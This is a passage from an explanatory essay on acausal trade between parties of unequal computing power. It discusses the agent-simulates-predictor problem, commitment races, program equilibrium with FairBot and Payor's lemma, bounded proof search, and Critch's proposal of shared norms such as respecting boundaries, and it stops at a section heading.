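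The agent therefore does better with less computing power and more reason to trust the predictor. Computing power may not fully explain why the other agent lost the million, because that agent also had less reason to trust the predictor. Its axioms couldn't show that the predictor's axioms were consistent, and one could argue that such an agent is right to take both boxes.

### Choosing a policy before simulating

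The agent in these examples goes wrong by simulating before it decides, and the proposed fix is to reverse the order. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, which collects posts about the problem, lists Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. Soares and Fallenstein note that the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies instead of single actions. An agent that chooses a policy can always imitate one that chooses after observing, by picking the policy that the other agent in effect follows, but the reverse isn't true. To solve the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the policy must also assign actions to what the agent might calculate.

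The agent first thinks too briefly to work out the predictor's answer. At this stage it knows only that the predictor tends to foresee what agents like it will do. It compares the policy "take one box whatever my simulation shows" with "take both boxes whatever my simulation shows", and expects the first to earn about a million dollars and the second about a thousand. It adopts the first policy, runs whatever simulations it likes, and takes one box. In the number game, the same agent might adopt the policy of writing 5 whatever it learns about the human.

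The agent must decide how long to think before choosing, but the method doesn't specify when to stop. If it chooses too late, it will already have worked out the predictor's answer. It may not yet know whether the predictor is accurate if it chooses too early, or it may misjudge what the other party wants. In the number game, there is also the earlier problem that the human may not realise the agent has such a policy.

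Chris Leong asks in the title of another post on the LessWrong page whether the "agent simulates predictor" problem is a fair test. Decision theorists usually call a problem fair if it rewards agents for what they choose, or would choose, and not for how they reach their choice. For example, a game that paid a million dollars to anyone who chose alphabetically wouldn't show that choosing alphabetically is rational.

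The problem is fair by the usual definition, because any agent would receive the million if the predictor could see that it would take one box, however it reached that choice. One complaint is that the problem contradicts itself, since the predictor's action depends on what the agent will do, yet the agent is supposed to treat the prediction as if it would be the same whatever the agent did. But only the agent makes this mistake, and the prediction is still correct.

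Another objection is that an agent that accurately simulates the predictor learns what it is about to do. If its choice is already determined by then, it made the real choice earlier, and the problem is just Newcomb's problem again. This seems right, but it supports the repair, because it gives the agent a reason to choose a policy at that earlier point.

The strongest reason for doubt is that a weak predictor can't be right about every strong agent. If an agent simulates the predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicted, no prediction about that agent can be correct. The problem therefore makes sense only for agents whose choice the predictor can work out with a short argument, such as those that take both boxes whatever they find. So in acausal trade, a stronger party that wants to be predictable has to keep its decision simple enough for the weaker one to follow.

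### The tyranny of the weak

Game theorists had found advantages in weakness long before Slepnev's example, but mostly in games that the same players repeat many times. In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied a repeated game between a player with no computational limits and one who can use only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. They called the limited player's advantage "the tyranny of the weak".

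Suppose two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the earlier sections. The weaker player builds a machine that repeats a cycle of three moves: cooperate, cooperate, defect. The machine continues the cycle only while the other player cooperates on every move. If the other player ever defects, the machine defects until the other player has cooperated twice in a row, and then restarts the cycle.

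The stronger player can work out exactly how this machine behaves. Going along with it earns 2, 2 and 0 in each cycle, an average of 1.33 per round, while defecting forever averages 1. The most tempting alternative is to defect on the second move of each cycle and then make amends, which earns 2, 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1.25. So the stronger player does best by going along. The weaker player then averages 2.33, more than the 2 it would get if both always cooperated.

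The weaker player can count on this because of a theorem by Gilboa and Samet. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* restates it as saying that the unlimited player has a single strategy that does as well as possible against every automaton of a certain kind. The strategy is to play long enough to learn how the automaton works, then play the best response to it forever. Learning takes a finite number of rounds, so it doesn't affect the long-run average payoff. Because this strategy is best against any such automaton, the weaker player can predict that the stronger one will use it, and can design an automaton to which the best response is generous.

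The theorem covers only *strongly connected* automata, which can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain that this rules out "vengeful" machines, which punish the other player forever for one early move. No strategy could be best against all of those, since the stronger player might trigger the punishment before learning which move causes it.

Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until the other player enters a secret sequence of moves. A machine with n states can hold a sequence of n − 1 moves, so a player facing a machine with 21 states might need about a million rounds to find the sequence. A simulator that could read the machine's design wouldn't have to play those rounds.

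If the players' interests are directly opposed, weakness gives no such advantage. According to the abstract of *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, the unlimited player in a repeated zero-sum game can hold the automaton down to the payoff it could have guaranteed itself anyway. But the stronger player may need to be far more powerful to do this. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, considered two players who both use automata and may choose them at random. If one player's automata have n states and the other's have n², or n to any fixed power, the player with the larger automata gains nothing in the limit as n grows. That player gains the full advantage only if its automata are at least exponentially larger.

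Ben-Porath also describes a result by Abraham Neyman in which limits on both players help both of them. When players with no limits repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times, they defect in the last round because nothing follows it, then in the round before, and so on back to the first. Neyman showed that they can cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is bounded, even if the bound is very large. Roughly, a machine with too few states to count the rounds can't time a defection for the last one.

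These results are only analogies for acausal trade. The machine in the example gets its extra share by watching what the stronger player does and retaliating later. A distant civilisation can't watch its partner and has no later round in which to retaliate.

### Results for games played once

Some results do apply to games that the players play only once. Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, describes two players who must each decide whether to factor the same large number, which means to split it into primes. If neither does, both pay a heavy penalty:

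| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 doesn't factor |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 doesn't factor | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose only Player 2 owns a quantum computer, so Player 1 cannot factor the number. Player 2 knows this and has to factor it. Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 1.

Now suppose Player 1 gets a quantum computer too. The old equilibrium remains, but there are two new ones: one in which Player 1 does the factoring, and one in which each player factors with probability 11/13. Player 1's payoff is only 1 in both new equilibria. A cautious Player 1 would refuse the computer, because being unable to factor guarantees that the other player will.

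This comparison relies on the worst equilibrium, and Player 1 might still get 3 with the computer. Seeman therefore gives a second game that has only one equilibrium before the change and one after. A subsidy of 2 for one of Player 1's actions lowers Player 1's payoff from 3 to 0, because the subsidy changes which action Player 1 will take, and Player 2 adjusts.

Seeman also proves that this can't happen in a two-player constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Improving a player's payoffs in such a game never lowers what that player gets in equilibrium. Seeman mentions a related result of Neyman's, that a player who learns something new can't lose by it if the others don't know that the player has learned it. This suggests that weakness is an advantage only if the other side knows about it, as when Player 2 factors the number because it knows that Player 1 can't.

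In other one-shot games, more computing power helps. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) reduces each player's payoff by a constant fraction for every step of computation the player takes. A player with a faster computer loses a smaller fraction per step because each step takes less time. In the paper's main example, Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he can factor it. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob always wins, since he could in principle find the factors.

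Fortnow and Santhanam prove that Bob always wins if some method factors numbers efficiently on average, and that otherwise the game has equilibria in which Alice gets the large payoff. This assumes that neither player's computer is too far ahead of the other's. If Bob's lead were larger, factoring would have to be correspondingly harder for Alice to win. So the player with more computing power doesn't automatically win, but being faster at factoring never hurts Bob, because he and Alice want opposite things.

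*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies players with unequal computing power, but it has less bearing on this question than its title suggests. In the paper, "trade" means that the players keep adjusting their strategies because they can't settle into an equilibrium, and nobody exchanges anything. Each player commits at the start to an endless sequence of moves that repeats after a fixed number of steps, and a player with more computing power has a longer repeating part.

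Li and Deng prove that two players with nearly equal power that grows without limit can reach an equilibrium in every game if their power always differs slightly. If their power is exactly equal, they may fail to reach one in some games. Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, shows why. If both players' sequences of moves repeat after 100 moves, either player can line its moves up with the other's and win every round. If one sequence repeats after 100 moves and the other after 101, every move in one meets every move in the other equally often, so neither player can line up its moves this way.

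Players in the model can't react to each other, but their payoffs are averages over infinitely many rounds, so it too is only an analogy for a single exchange. The model also covers only players of nearly equal power and doesn't show that the weaker one gains. Its most relevant result is that Matching Pennies has no equilibrium when players may pretend to be weaker than they are. A stronger party can always use less of its power, and the weaker party's advantage in the number game depends on the stronger one not doing so.

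### Commitment races

The agent in the number game would have done better to settle on a number before simulating the human. If both players reason this way, each will want to commit before learning what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*.

An agent that chooses purely by expected consequences, ignoring how its options came about, gives in to commitments it can't change and takes advantage of agents that will give in to its own. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

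Which party commits "first" depends on how much each has worked out about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Two civilisations that never meet can therefore be in a race to commit, even if one lived a billion years before the other. Kokotajlo thinks that acausal bargaining worsens the pressure to commit early. Others may be predicting an agent's thoughts, so it can't bluff, and the longer it thinks, the more of their commitments it may discover and feel bound to respect. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

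The number game shows how costly a race can be. Suppose each player can either commit to 9 without thinking further, or wait and respond to what it learns about the other. Two players who wait agree on 5 each:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 commits to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| Player 1 commits to 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Player 2 commits with probability x, Player 1 earns 9(1 − x) by committing and x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 4x by waiting. These are equal when x is 0.8. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each commits 80% of the time, so 64% of the time both commit and get nothing. They average $1.80 each, but each would get $5 if both waited.

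Smaller demands do much less damage. If a player who commits demands 6 instead of 9, the same calculation gives a 20% chance of committing and an average payoff of $4.80. But a player who expects the other to wait would rather demand 9.

Agents can make incompatible commitments without being greedy. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anybody who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. The two solutions sometimes differ, and years later the systems meet and go to war over the difference. Agents that can never affect each other couldn't fight, but a similar disagreement could prevent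 them from trading.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might fail to make wise commitments, because they have an incentive to commit before becoming wise. The parties would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a serious problem. The argument depends on how many agents give in to commitments they discover, since committing early to a greedy demand gains nothing against agents that refuse to give in.

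Commitments are risky for anyone who can't foresee their consequences. Another objection is therefore that a stronger party, which can foresee more, should make better commitments and win most races. This is true of commitments about the world in general, but learning that the weaker party has already committed to 9 doesn't help the stronger one if it then gives in. Knowing the other side's commitment helps only a party that has some policy other than making the best response to it.

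Such a policy can be more flexible than always writing 5. Suppose the agent in the number game gives in to a 9 only half the time. The human then averages $4.50 by writing 9 and gets $5 by writing 5, so she has no reason to be greedy. If she writes 9 anyway, the agent averages 50 cents, whereas an agent that always writes 5 would get nothing. In general, the agent can accept any demand d above 5 with a probability slightly below 5/d. If the human sincerely believes that 6 is her fair share, the deal then fails only about one time in six.

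This policy makes a race less attractive and a disagreement about fairness less damaging. But the human still has to expect the policy, or she will write 9 anyway.

### When weakness helps

The weaker party gains from its weakness only if the stronger party's best response is what the weaker party wants. This holds in the number game and in Seeman's factoring game, where both players lose if their choices don't fit together. It doesn't hold when the players' interests are directly opposed, or in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best response to any choice.

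The stronger party also has to know what the weaker one will do, or it can't give in. The weaker party has to be fairly confident that the stronger one will give in. In the number game, the human should write 9 only if she thinks there is more than a 5/9 chance that the agent will accept it, assuming the agent would otherwise write 5.

These conditions are hard to combine with acausal trade. A stronger party that best-responds to what it finds will give in to a 9, but it will also withhold its gift when it finds that the weaker party has given. A stronger party that cooperates conditionally has chosen its policy before running the simulation, so it can also choose beforehand which terms to accept. A weaker party therefore usually can't trade with a partner it could exploit in the number game.

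An exception would arise if the stronger party's policy were to accept any trade that left it better off than no trade. A weaker party that knew this could offer very little and still receive a full gift in return. But the stronger party has no obvious reason to be this generous, and could instead demand most of the gains.

Being predictable helps the weaker party more than being weak does, because a conditional cooperator won't cooperate with a partner whose choice is too hard to predict. The stronger party also benefits from being predictable, if a short argument is enough to show what its policy is.

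## Can a weaker party reason about a stronger one without simulating it?

Suppose a machine shuffles a deck of cards for a year. Finding out which card ends up on top requires retracing every shuffle, but anyone can tell that the deck still holds four aces, because shuffling only rearranges the cards. This argument stays the same length however long the machine runs.

A weaker party might reason about a stronger one in the same way. It can't reproduce the stronger party's deliberations, but it doesn't need to if those deliberations are certain to end in a particular rule, such as giving if and only if the other side gives. The problem is harder when each party's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Logicians and game theorists have studied this using programs that read each other's code.

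### Programs that cooperate on the strength of a proof

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player in a one-off game submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can compare its own text with the other player's program and cooperate only if the two are identical. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it defects. Critch (2016) calls this kind of test fragile. One extra space in either text would end the cooperation, and two civilisations that have never met would be unlikely to write the same program character for character.

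FairBot, a program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), looks for a proof about what the other program does. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. So it is a conditional cooperator that predicts by proof instead of by simulation. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot easily finds the proof. Against a program that always defects, there is no proof to find, as long as FairBot's axioms are consistent. (Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so a FairBot that used them would cooperate with anybody.)

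It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they seem to be waiting for each other. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, answers the question. It states that if □x → x is provable, where □x means "it is provable that x", then x is provable too. That is, if one can prove that a proof of x would make x true, one can prove x itself.

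Let x be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If x were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and x would be true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this, so □x → x is provable. By Löb's theorem, x is provable. Each FairBot therefore finds its proof, and both cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short version of this derivation and adds the assumption that the axioms prove only true statements.

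Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If FairBot cooperates with a program, that program must be cooperating too, so its owner gets 2 rather than the 3 that comes from exploiting a cooperator. If FairBot defects, the owner gets at most 1.

A weaker party that knew it was facing a FairBot could always cooperate, without proving anything. But if it always cooperated, a stronger party that always defects would exploit it, and so would some conditional cooperators. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes one called PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. Being able to prove some things about the stronger party therefore protects the weaker one and makes it an acceptable partner to parties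 like PrudentBot.

### Payor's lemma

The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs an extra sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a lemma that supports the same kind of cooperation without that sentence. The lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then so is x. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch puts the argument at about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen using Löb's theorem.

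Let x be the statement that both parties cooperate. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the parties verify that they will cooperate, they will. Suppose each party cooperates if it can prove that both are trustworthy in this sense. Then the lemma's assumption holds, namely that if their trustworthiness is provable, both cooperate.

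The derivation uses two rules about provability. *Necessitation* allows us to infer □A once we have proved A. *Distributivity* means that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.

| Line | Formula | Justification | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True for any x | If the pair cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, necessitation and distributivity | If the pair provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
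| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If the pair is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | If the pair provably cooperates, it cooperates, so it is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4, necessitation | The pair is provably trustworthy |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 | The pair cooperates |

The weaker party gets line 3 by reading both parties' rules, and the rest is logic. The stronger party can go through the same lines on its own. The weaker party never has to work out what the stronger party thinks about what the weaker party thinks, and so on. Neither has to wait for the other to finish, because the argument is about what is provable, not what anyone has proved so far.

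*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) measures how deeply the reasoning nests. It goes two levels deep with Payor's approach ("I imagine you imagining me, and we're done") and four with Löb's. The author concluded in a follow-up that the program analysed in the post was just the original FairBot, so the shallower nesting presumably comes from the way of reasoning rather than a better program.

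The parties don't need the same axioms. In Critch's theorem about groups, each member can have its own proof system, provided that it includes ordinary arithmetic, and a statement counts as verified only if every member's system proves it. A stronger party could have far more powerful axioms without preventing the agreement, because the six lines use only what the weaker party also has. Cooperation through Löb's theorem is more fragile, and Demski (2025) warns in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that a small difference in the strength of the parties' axioms can determine whether it succeeds, even if both sets of axioms are almost certainly sound. The agent with weaker axioms that lost its million in the previous section had this kind of problem.

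### How much proof search each party needs

So far, the parties have been able to search through proofs of any length. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) shows what happens when proof length is limited.

A bounded FairBot looks only at proofs up to some number of characters. Proving that a proof exists also takes characters, so each step from "x" to "x is provable within the limit" leaves fewer for the rest of the argument. If the limit is too low, the FairBot runs out of characters before the argument is complete and defects, even though its partner would have been willing to cooperate.

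Critch gives each agent a budget for proof length, made up of a base amount and an allowance that grows with the length of the other agent's program, since proofs about longer programs take more space to write. The theorem guarantees that two such agents cooperate if both base amounts are above some threshold, even if the amounts differ. If the threshold were 100,000 characters, an agent with a base amount of a million would cooperate with one whose base amount was 10^30.

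A threshold exists because large numbers can be written in few digits. A million has 7 digits and 10^30 has 31, so raising an agent's budget from a million to 10^30 makes it 10^24 times as large but adds only 24 characters to the agent's program and to each proof sentence that mentions the budget. As budgets grow, the room available soon exceeds the room needed to write about them.

The weaker party's reasoning budget has to grow with the length of the stronger party's program, not its running time. A short program that runs for a billion years could be easier to reason about than a long one that finishes in a second. But if the stronger party's choice depends on every detail of an enormous mind, the program is enormous too, and the weaker party would need a correspondingly large budget.

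A budget in characters is also different from computing power. If a party tries every string of symbols from an alphabet of 50, each extra character multiplies the work by 50, so a party with a trillion times as much computing power can search strings only about seven characters longer. Two parties that searched this way would have nearly equal budgets, even if their computers were very unequal. But both budgets would be tiny. There are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and a formal proof about any interesting program would surely be longer than 100 characters. To find such a proof, a party has to search more cleverly, and the stronger party may well be better at that.

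The stronger party doesn't have to search for proofs, because it can simulate the weaker one. Suppose it does so and gives if and only if the weaker party gives, while the weaker party gives if and only if it finds a proof that the stronger one will. Let x be "the weaker party gives". A proof of x is easy to extend into a proof that the stronger party gives, since the stronger party copies the weaker one. The weaker party gives when it finds that proof. So □x → x is provable, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

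With a large enough budget, the weaker party should therefore find its proof and give, and the stronger one should see this and give too. The simulation ends because the weaker party's search is finite. The arrangement suits their unequal computing power, since the weaker party reasons about a short rule while the stronger one replays a long search.

### When neither side can read the other's program

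In all of these results, each party can read the other's program, but two parties who never meet can't do that. Even if the stronger party can reconstruct the weaker one's program, the weaker party knows only its own rule, so it can't prove line 3 of Payor's derivation, which depends on both parties' rules.

A weaker party that can't simulate its partner can still prove that, if the partner follows a certain rule, the partner will give if and only if the weaker party gives. If the weaker party thinks partners who follow this rule are common enough to make giving worth the risk, it should give. A stronger party that had reconstructed this reasoning could verify that the weaker one will give.

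Without the proof, the weaker party might worry that two conditional cooperators would get stuck waiting for each other. But the proof doesn't show how common conditional cooperators are. The weaker party has to estimate that from its beliefs about the universe and the kinds of agent in it.

Perhaps the parties could reason about what is probable instead of what is provable. Demski explains why Löb's theorem is a poor starting point for this. With proofs, trusting one's own belief in x is equivalent to believing x, but a person reasoning with probabilities can be confident that her opinion about x is accurate while thinking that x is very unlikely. Payor's lemma looks more promising, since it needs only necessitation and distributivity. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) proposes a probabilistic version, though its author later found some of the post's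 framing confused. By late 2025, Demski hadn't found a way to turn the lemma into a general method for making decisions under uncertainty.

### Could the stronger party make itself easy to reason about?

A stronger party that wants to trade could make the weaker party's task easier by letting a short program that nothing can override make the decision, rather than its whole mind. The program might be "simulate the other party, and give if it gives". Only its text would have to be short, so it could use as much computing power as it needed. The stronger party would lose some flexibility, because the program couldn't respond sensibly to things its designers hadn't foreseen.

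But the weaker party can't see any of this. It would need to know that the program exists and that the rest of the stronger party can't interfere with it. If they could meet, the weaker party might ask to inspect the machinery, though the stronger party might be clever enough to show it a fake. At a distance, the weaker party can't tell whether the stronger one has restricted itself at all.

The weaker party's confidence can therefore depend only on how many parties in its partner's position would simplify themselves, not on whether its actual partner has. The main evidence about that is whether they would have good reason to. They would if weaker parties expected it, because weaker parties would then give something in return. If weaker parties didn't expect it, a stronger party that simplified itself would get nothing in return and be worse off. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so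 the weaker party may not be able to work out which to hold by reasoning about incentives.

A stronger party that best-responds is also tempted to cheat, because it would rather take the weaker party's cooperation and stay free not to return it. Being easy to reason about doesn't remove this temptation, because a stronger party has no reason to make its policy plain unless it already wants to cooperate conditionally.

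Even if stronger parties do simplify themselves, the weaker party still has to guess what their programs count as giving. It doesn't have to guess the exact text, since FairBot-style cooperation depends only on what a program does. But a program that requires 10% of the weaker party's effort is about as short as one that requires 20%, and a party that gives 10% would satisfy only the first. The parties might do better to look for terms that nearly everyone would find obvious. Reasoning like Payor's could then support a norm shared by many parties as easily as a deal between two.

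### Beyond proofs

One might object that proofs are the wrong model of acausal trade. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-complete, so very probably no efficient method works for every statement. Also, nobody has shown how to extend the results naturally from FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma to anything much more complicated.

Payor's lemma partly answers the first complaint. If both parties know it, each can skip most of the search and check whether the two rules fit the lemma, so they don't need a method that works for every statement. But this works only if the rules have the right form, which makes the second complaint more serious. Demski notes that Critch's rule is a fixed strategy for a known game, and that it needs a definition of "cooperate" to start with. A civilisation deciding what to do with a galaxy has no option already defined as "cooperate".

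Löb's theorem suggests a more general procedure, which is to take the action with the best provable result. The proof-searching agents in the previous section used essentially this procedure. Demski singles it out as particularly fragile.

The objection seems right if proofs are meant to describe literally how distant civilisations would deal with each other. It has less force against the narrower conclusion that mutual prediction needn't lead to an infinite regress. Different mathematics might support that conclusion in richer settings, and recent work has explored this possibility.

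In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict themselves along with everything else. Their motivation is AI systems that must learn alongside other learning systems. A conventional agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but treats its own decision-making as outside that world. An *embedded* agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent and its future actions. Learning about itself can therefore change its predictions about other agents.

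These agents don't need to read each other's programs. They start by giving higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, because part of the description covers both. So an embedded agent initially expects, to some degree, that others resemble it, and its own choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with this starting point, the agent's way of choosing always carries some information about its surroundings. That information could be very slight, though, and a much stronger party may not closely resemble the agent.

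The guarantee that agents will predict accurately depends on a condition called a *grain of truth*, which requires that the universes an agent considers possible include the one it is actually in, with the other agents in it. If the condition holds, the agent's predictions converge on the truth as it observes more, and the agents can predict each other consistently without an infinite regress.

The condition doesn't explicitly require equal power, but a much weaker agent would struggle to meet it. If it can consider only universes that it has enough computing power to work through, none of them will contain an accurate copy of the stronger agent. The stronger agent can still model the weaker one accurately, so the imbalance from one-way simulation returns. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues design do satisfy the condition, but they rely on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that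 answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. No real computer could do this, and giving every agent an oracle removes the inequality in computing power.

Convergence also requires observations, and parties who never meet have not observed each other. They would have to act on their initial probabilities, whether or not those were sensible.

A weaker party could still use a hypothesis far too simple to be a true description of the stronger one, as long as the hypothesis correctly predicts whether the stronger one will reciprocate. Working out the consequences of such a hypothesis takes very little computing power. But the guarantee doesn't cover a hypothesis like this, so the weaker party needs some other reason to believe it. Because the weaker party hasn't observed any particular partner, that reason would probably have to apply to a great many possible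 partners at once.

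## Can shared norms replace a model of each partner?

Critch (2026) points out in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that a large group is often easier to predict than its members. For example, anyone who knows San Francisco can predict a traffic jam on the Bay Bridge tomorrow, but nobody could list the drivers who will be stuck in it. A weaker party that can't model any particular stronger one might therefore ask what a great many civilisations would agree on, and act on that instead.

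Critch had already proposed this change of focus in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He thinks that people worry too much about deals with one imagined partner and that agreement on simple, widely recognisable norms matters more.

### From single trades to norms

In Critch's telling of the usual story, humanity simulates an alien civilisation that is simulating humanity, and so on. The two reach a deal through these nested simulations. Humanity makes some of the beautiful paperclips that the aliens value, and the aliens give some animals happy lives.

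Critch accepts that such parties could have something to offer each other, but he considers simulation a wasteful way to reach an agreement. In a comment under the later essay, he describes a short program that starts at 0, adds 3 repeatedly while the total is below 1,000, and then prints the total, 1,002. People who work this out have probably never thought of 501, one of the totals along the way, so they have reasoned about the program without simulating it. Civilisations could reason about each other in the same way, and Payor's lemma lets them do so without an infinite regress.

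A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suggests that simulation may sometimes be worthwhile, since a party could get most of its information from arguments and still run a few simulations. The commenter adds that belief in such simulations affects causal decision theorists. One that thinks it may be inside a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, because its choice there would affect what the simulator does. But only the stronger party can run accurate simulations of the other, so the weaker one still has to rely on argument.

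Critch also considers one-to-one trades inefficient. A civilisation does better by producing something that many others value, so that many of them reciprocate at once. With one partner, as before, giving is worthwhile if the probability r of reciprocation is above k/b, where k is the value of what the civilisation gives up and b is the value of the partner's help. With N partners who all value the same gift, the threshold falls to k/(Nb). If k is 1 and b is 0.5 for each partner, a trade with a single partner is never worthwhile, but with 1,000 partners r only has to exceed 0.2%.

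One gift can serve so many partners only if satisfying one of them doesn't use it up. If a thousand civilisations want animals to live well wherever they are, the same happy animals satisfy them all. This also makes free-riding easier. A civilisation that cares about animals elsewhere benefits when they are happy even if it gives nothing, and its partners can't withhold that benefit from it alone.

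Critch ranks agreement on norms above both kinds of trade. He imagines an "acausal society" in which each civilisation has some influence over what the whole society values or tolerates. Its members could agree, for example, to avoid harming third parties or to refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do in an embargo. Norms like these would give the weaker party a coarse model, one that predicts a few facts about an agent's conduct without reproducing its reasoning. A single coarse model could cover many partners. Another commenter compares this to using concepts like "government", "culture" and "economy" to predict roughly how people on Earth will behave, without simulating each person.

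Somebody also asked why civilisations would settle for norms when they could merge all their values into a single goal. Critch replied that merging leaves a party vulnerable. For example, if the parties add their utilities together, one that has rewritten itself to want everything ten times as strongly gets a much larger say. Multiplying their gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does, prevents this, because the product becomes ten times as large for every possible deal and the ranking of deals stays the same. So before merging, the parties would need rules about whether, how and how far to merge, and Critch regards those rules as more fundamental.

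### Boundaries

Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions, in physical space or in something more abstract. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch thinks "copy each season's fashions" seems a shallower norm than "ask before entering my home" because only the latter is about respecting a boundary.

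He gives two reasons to expect other civilisations to care about boundaries. Moral beings need boundaries in order to exist and function. Boundaries are also observable, so someone reflecting on a norm about them can easily imagine many others reflecting on the same norm. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) had already described boundaries as a key concept missing from utility theory.

This norm could apply even to civilisations that can never reach each other. One of Critch's examples is that a distant civilisation should get our consent before invading our surroundings with copies of itself or its artifacts. It couldn't send them, but somebody here might build them as their side of an acausal trade, so the norm would rule out some trades.

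The norm could also govern how each civilisation treats the beings in its own territory. If civilisations elsewhere care about that treatment, respecting those beings' boundaries gives those civilisations something they value, and a weak civilisation can do this as well as a strong one.

### Meeting in Paris

Civilisations that can't communicate still need a way to arrive at the same norm. The 2026 essay discusses *Schelling points*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. These are answers that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to find them obvious. Critch introduces them with three versions of a story in which two friends have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow but haven't chosen a place or time.

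- In Version A, you have lost your phone and computer. Your friend may have sent you the details and may assume that you received them.
- In Version B, the phone network and internet are down across Paris. Each of you knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*.
- In Version C, ten people picked at random from everyone alive in 2026 join the two of you. All twelve are trying to go where the largest part of the group will go, and this too is common knowledge.

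Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon in every version. He expects them to be more confident in Version B than in Version A, and most confident in Version C.

In Version B, both friends know they are trying to make the same guess. If one place seems even slightly more likely than the others, each friend has a reason to choose it and to expect the other to do so, which makes it much more likely than the others.

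In Version C, group size also matters, as Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem concerns majority votes between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Suppose each member of a group independently gives a certain answer with probability 0.6. A prediction that one particular member will give that answer is right 60% of the time. A prediction that the majority will give it is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

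This improvement depends on independence. If all 101 members copied the same teacher, the majority would be no easier to predict than the teacher. Now suppose the members don't copy anyone, but some fact about the universe influences them all. If the fact holds, each member gives the answer with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.4. The person making the prediction considers the two cases equally likely. Each member still gives the answer 60% of the time overall, but the majority behaves very differently:

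| Group size | Chance that the majority gives the answer, if members are independent | The same chance, if an unknown fact influences them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 51% |

In the last column, a large crowd is *harder* to predict than one member. Averaging over many members cancels out their individual quirks, but it doesn't reveal which kind of universe they live in. Critch's strangers come independently from a population that readers know well. A civilisation that has never observed another is worse off, because it is mainly uncertain about the population itself.

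### The participation effect

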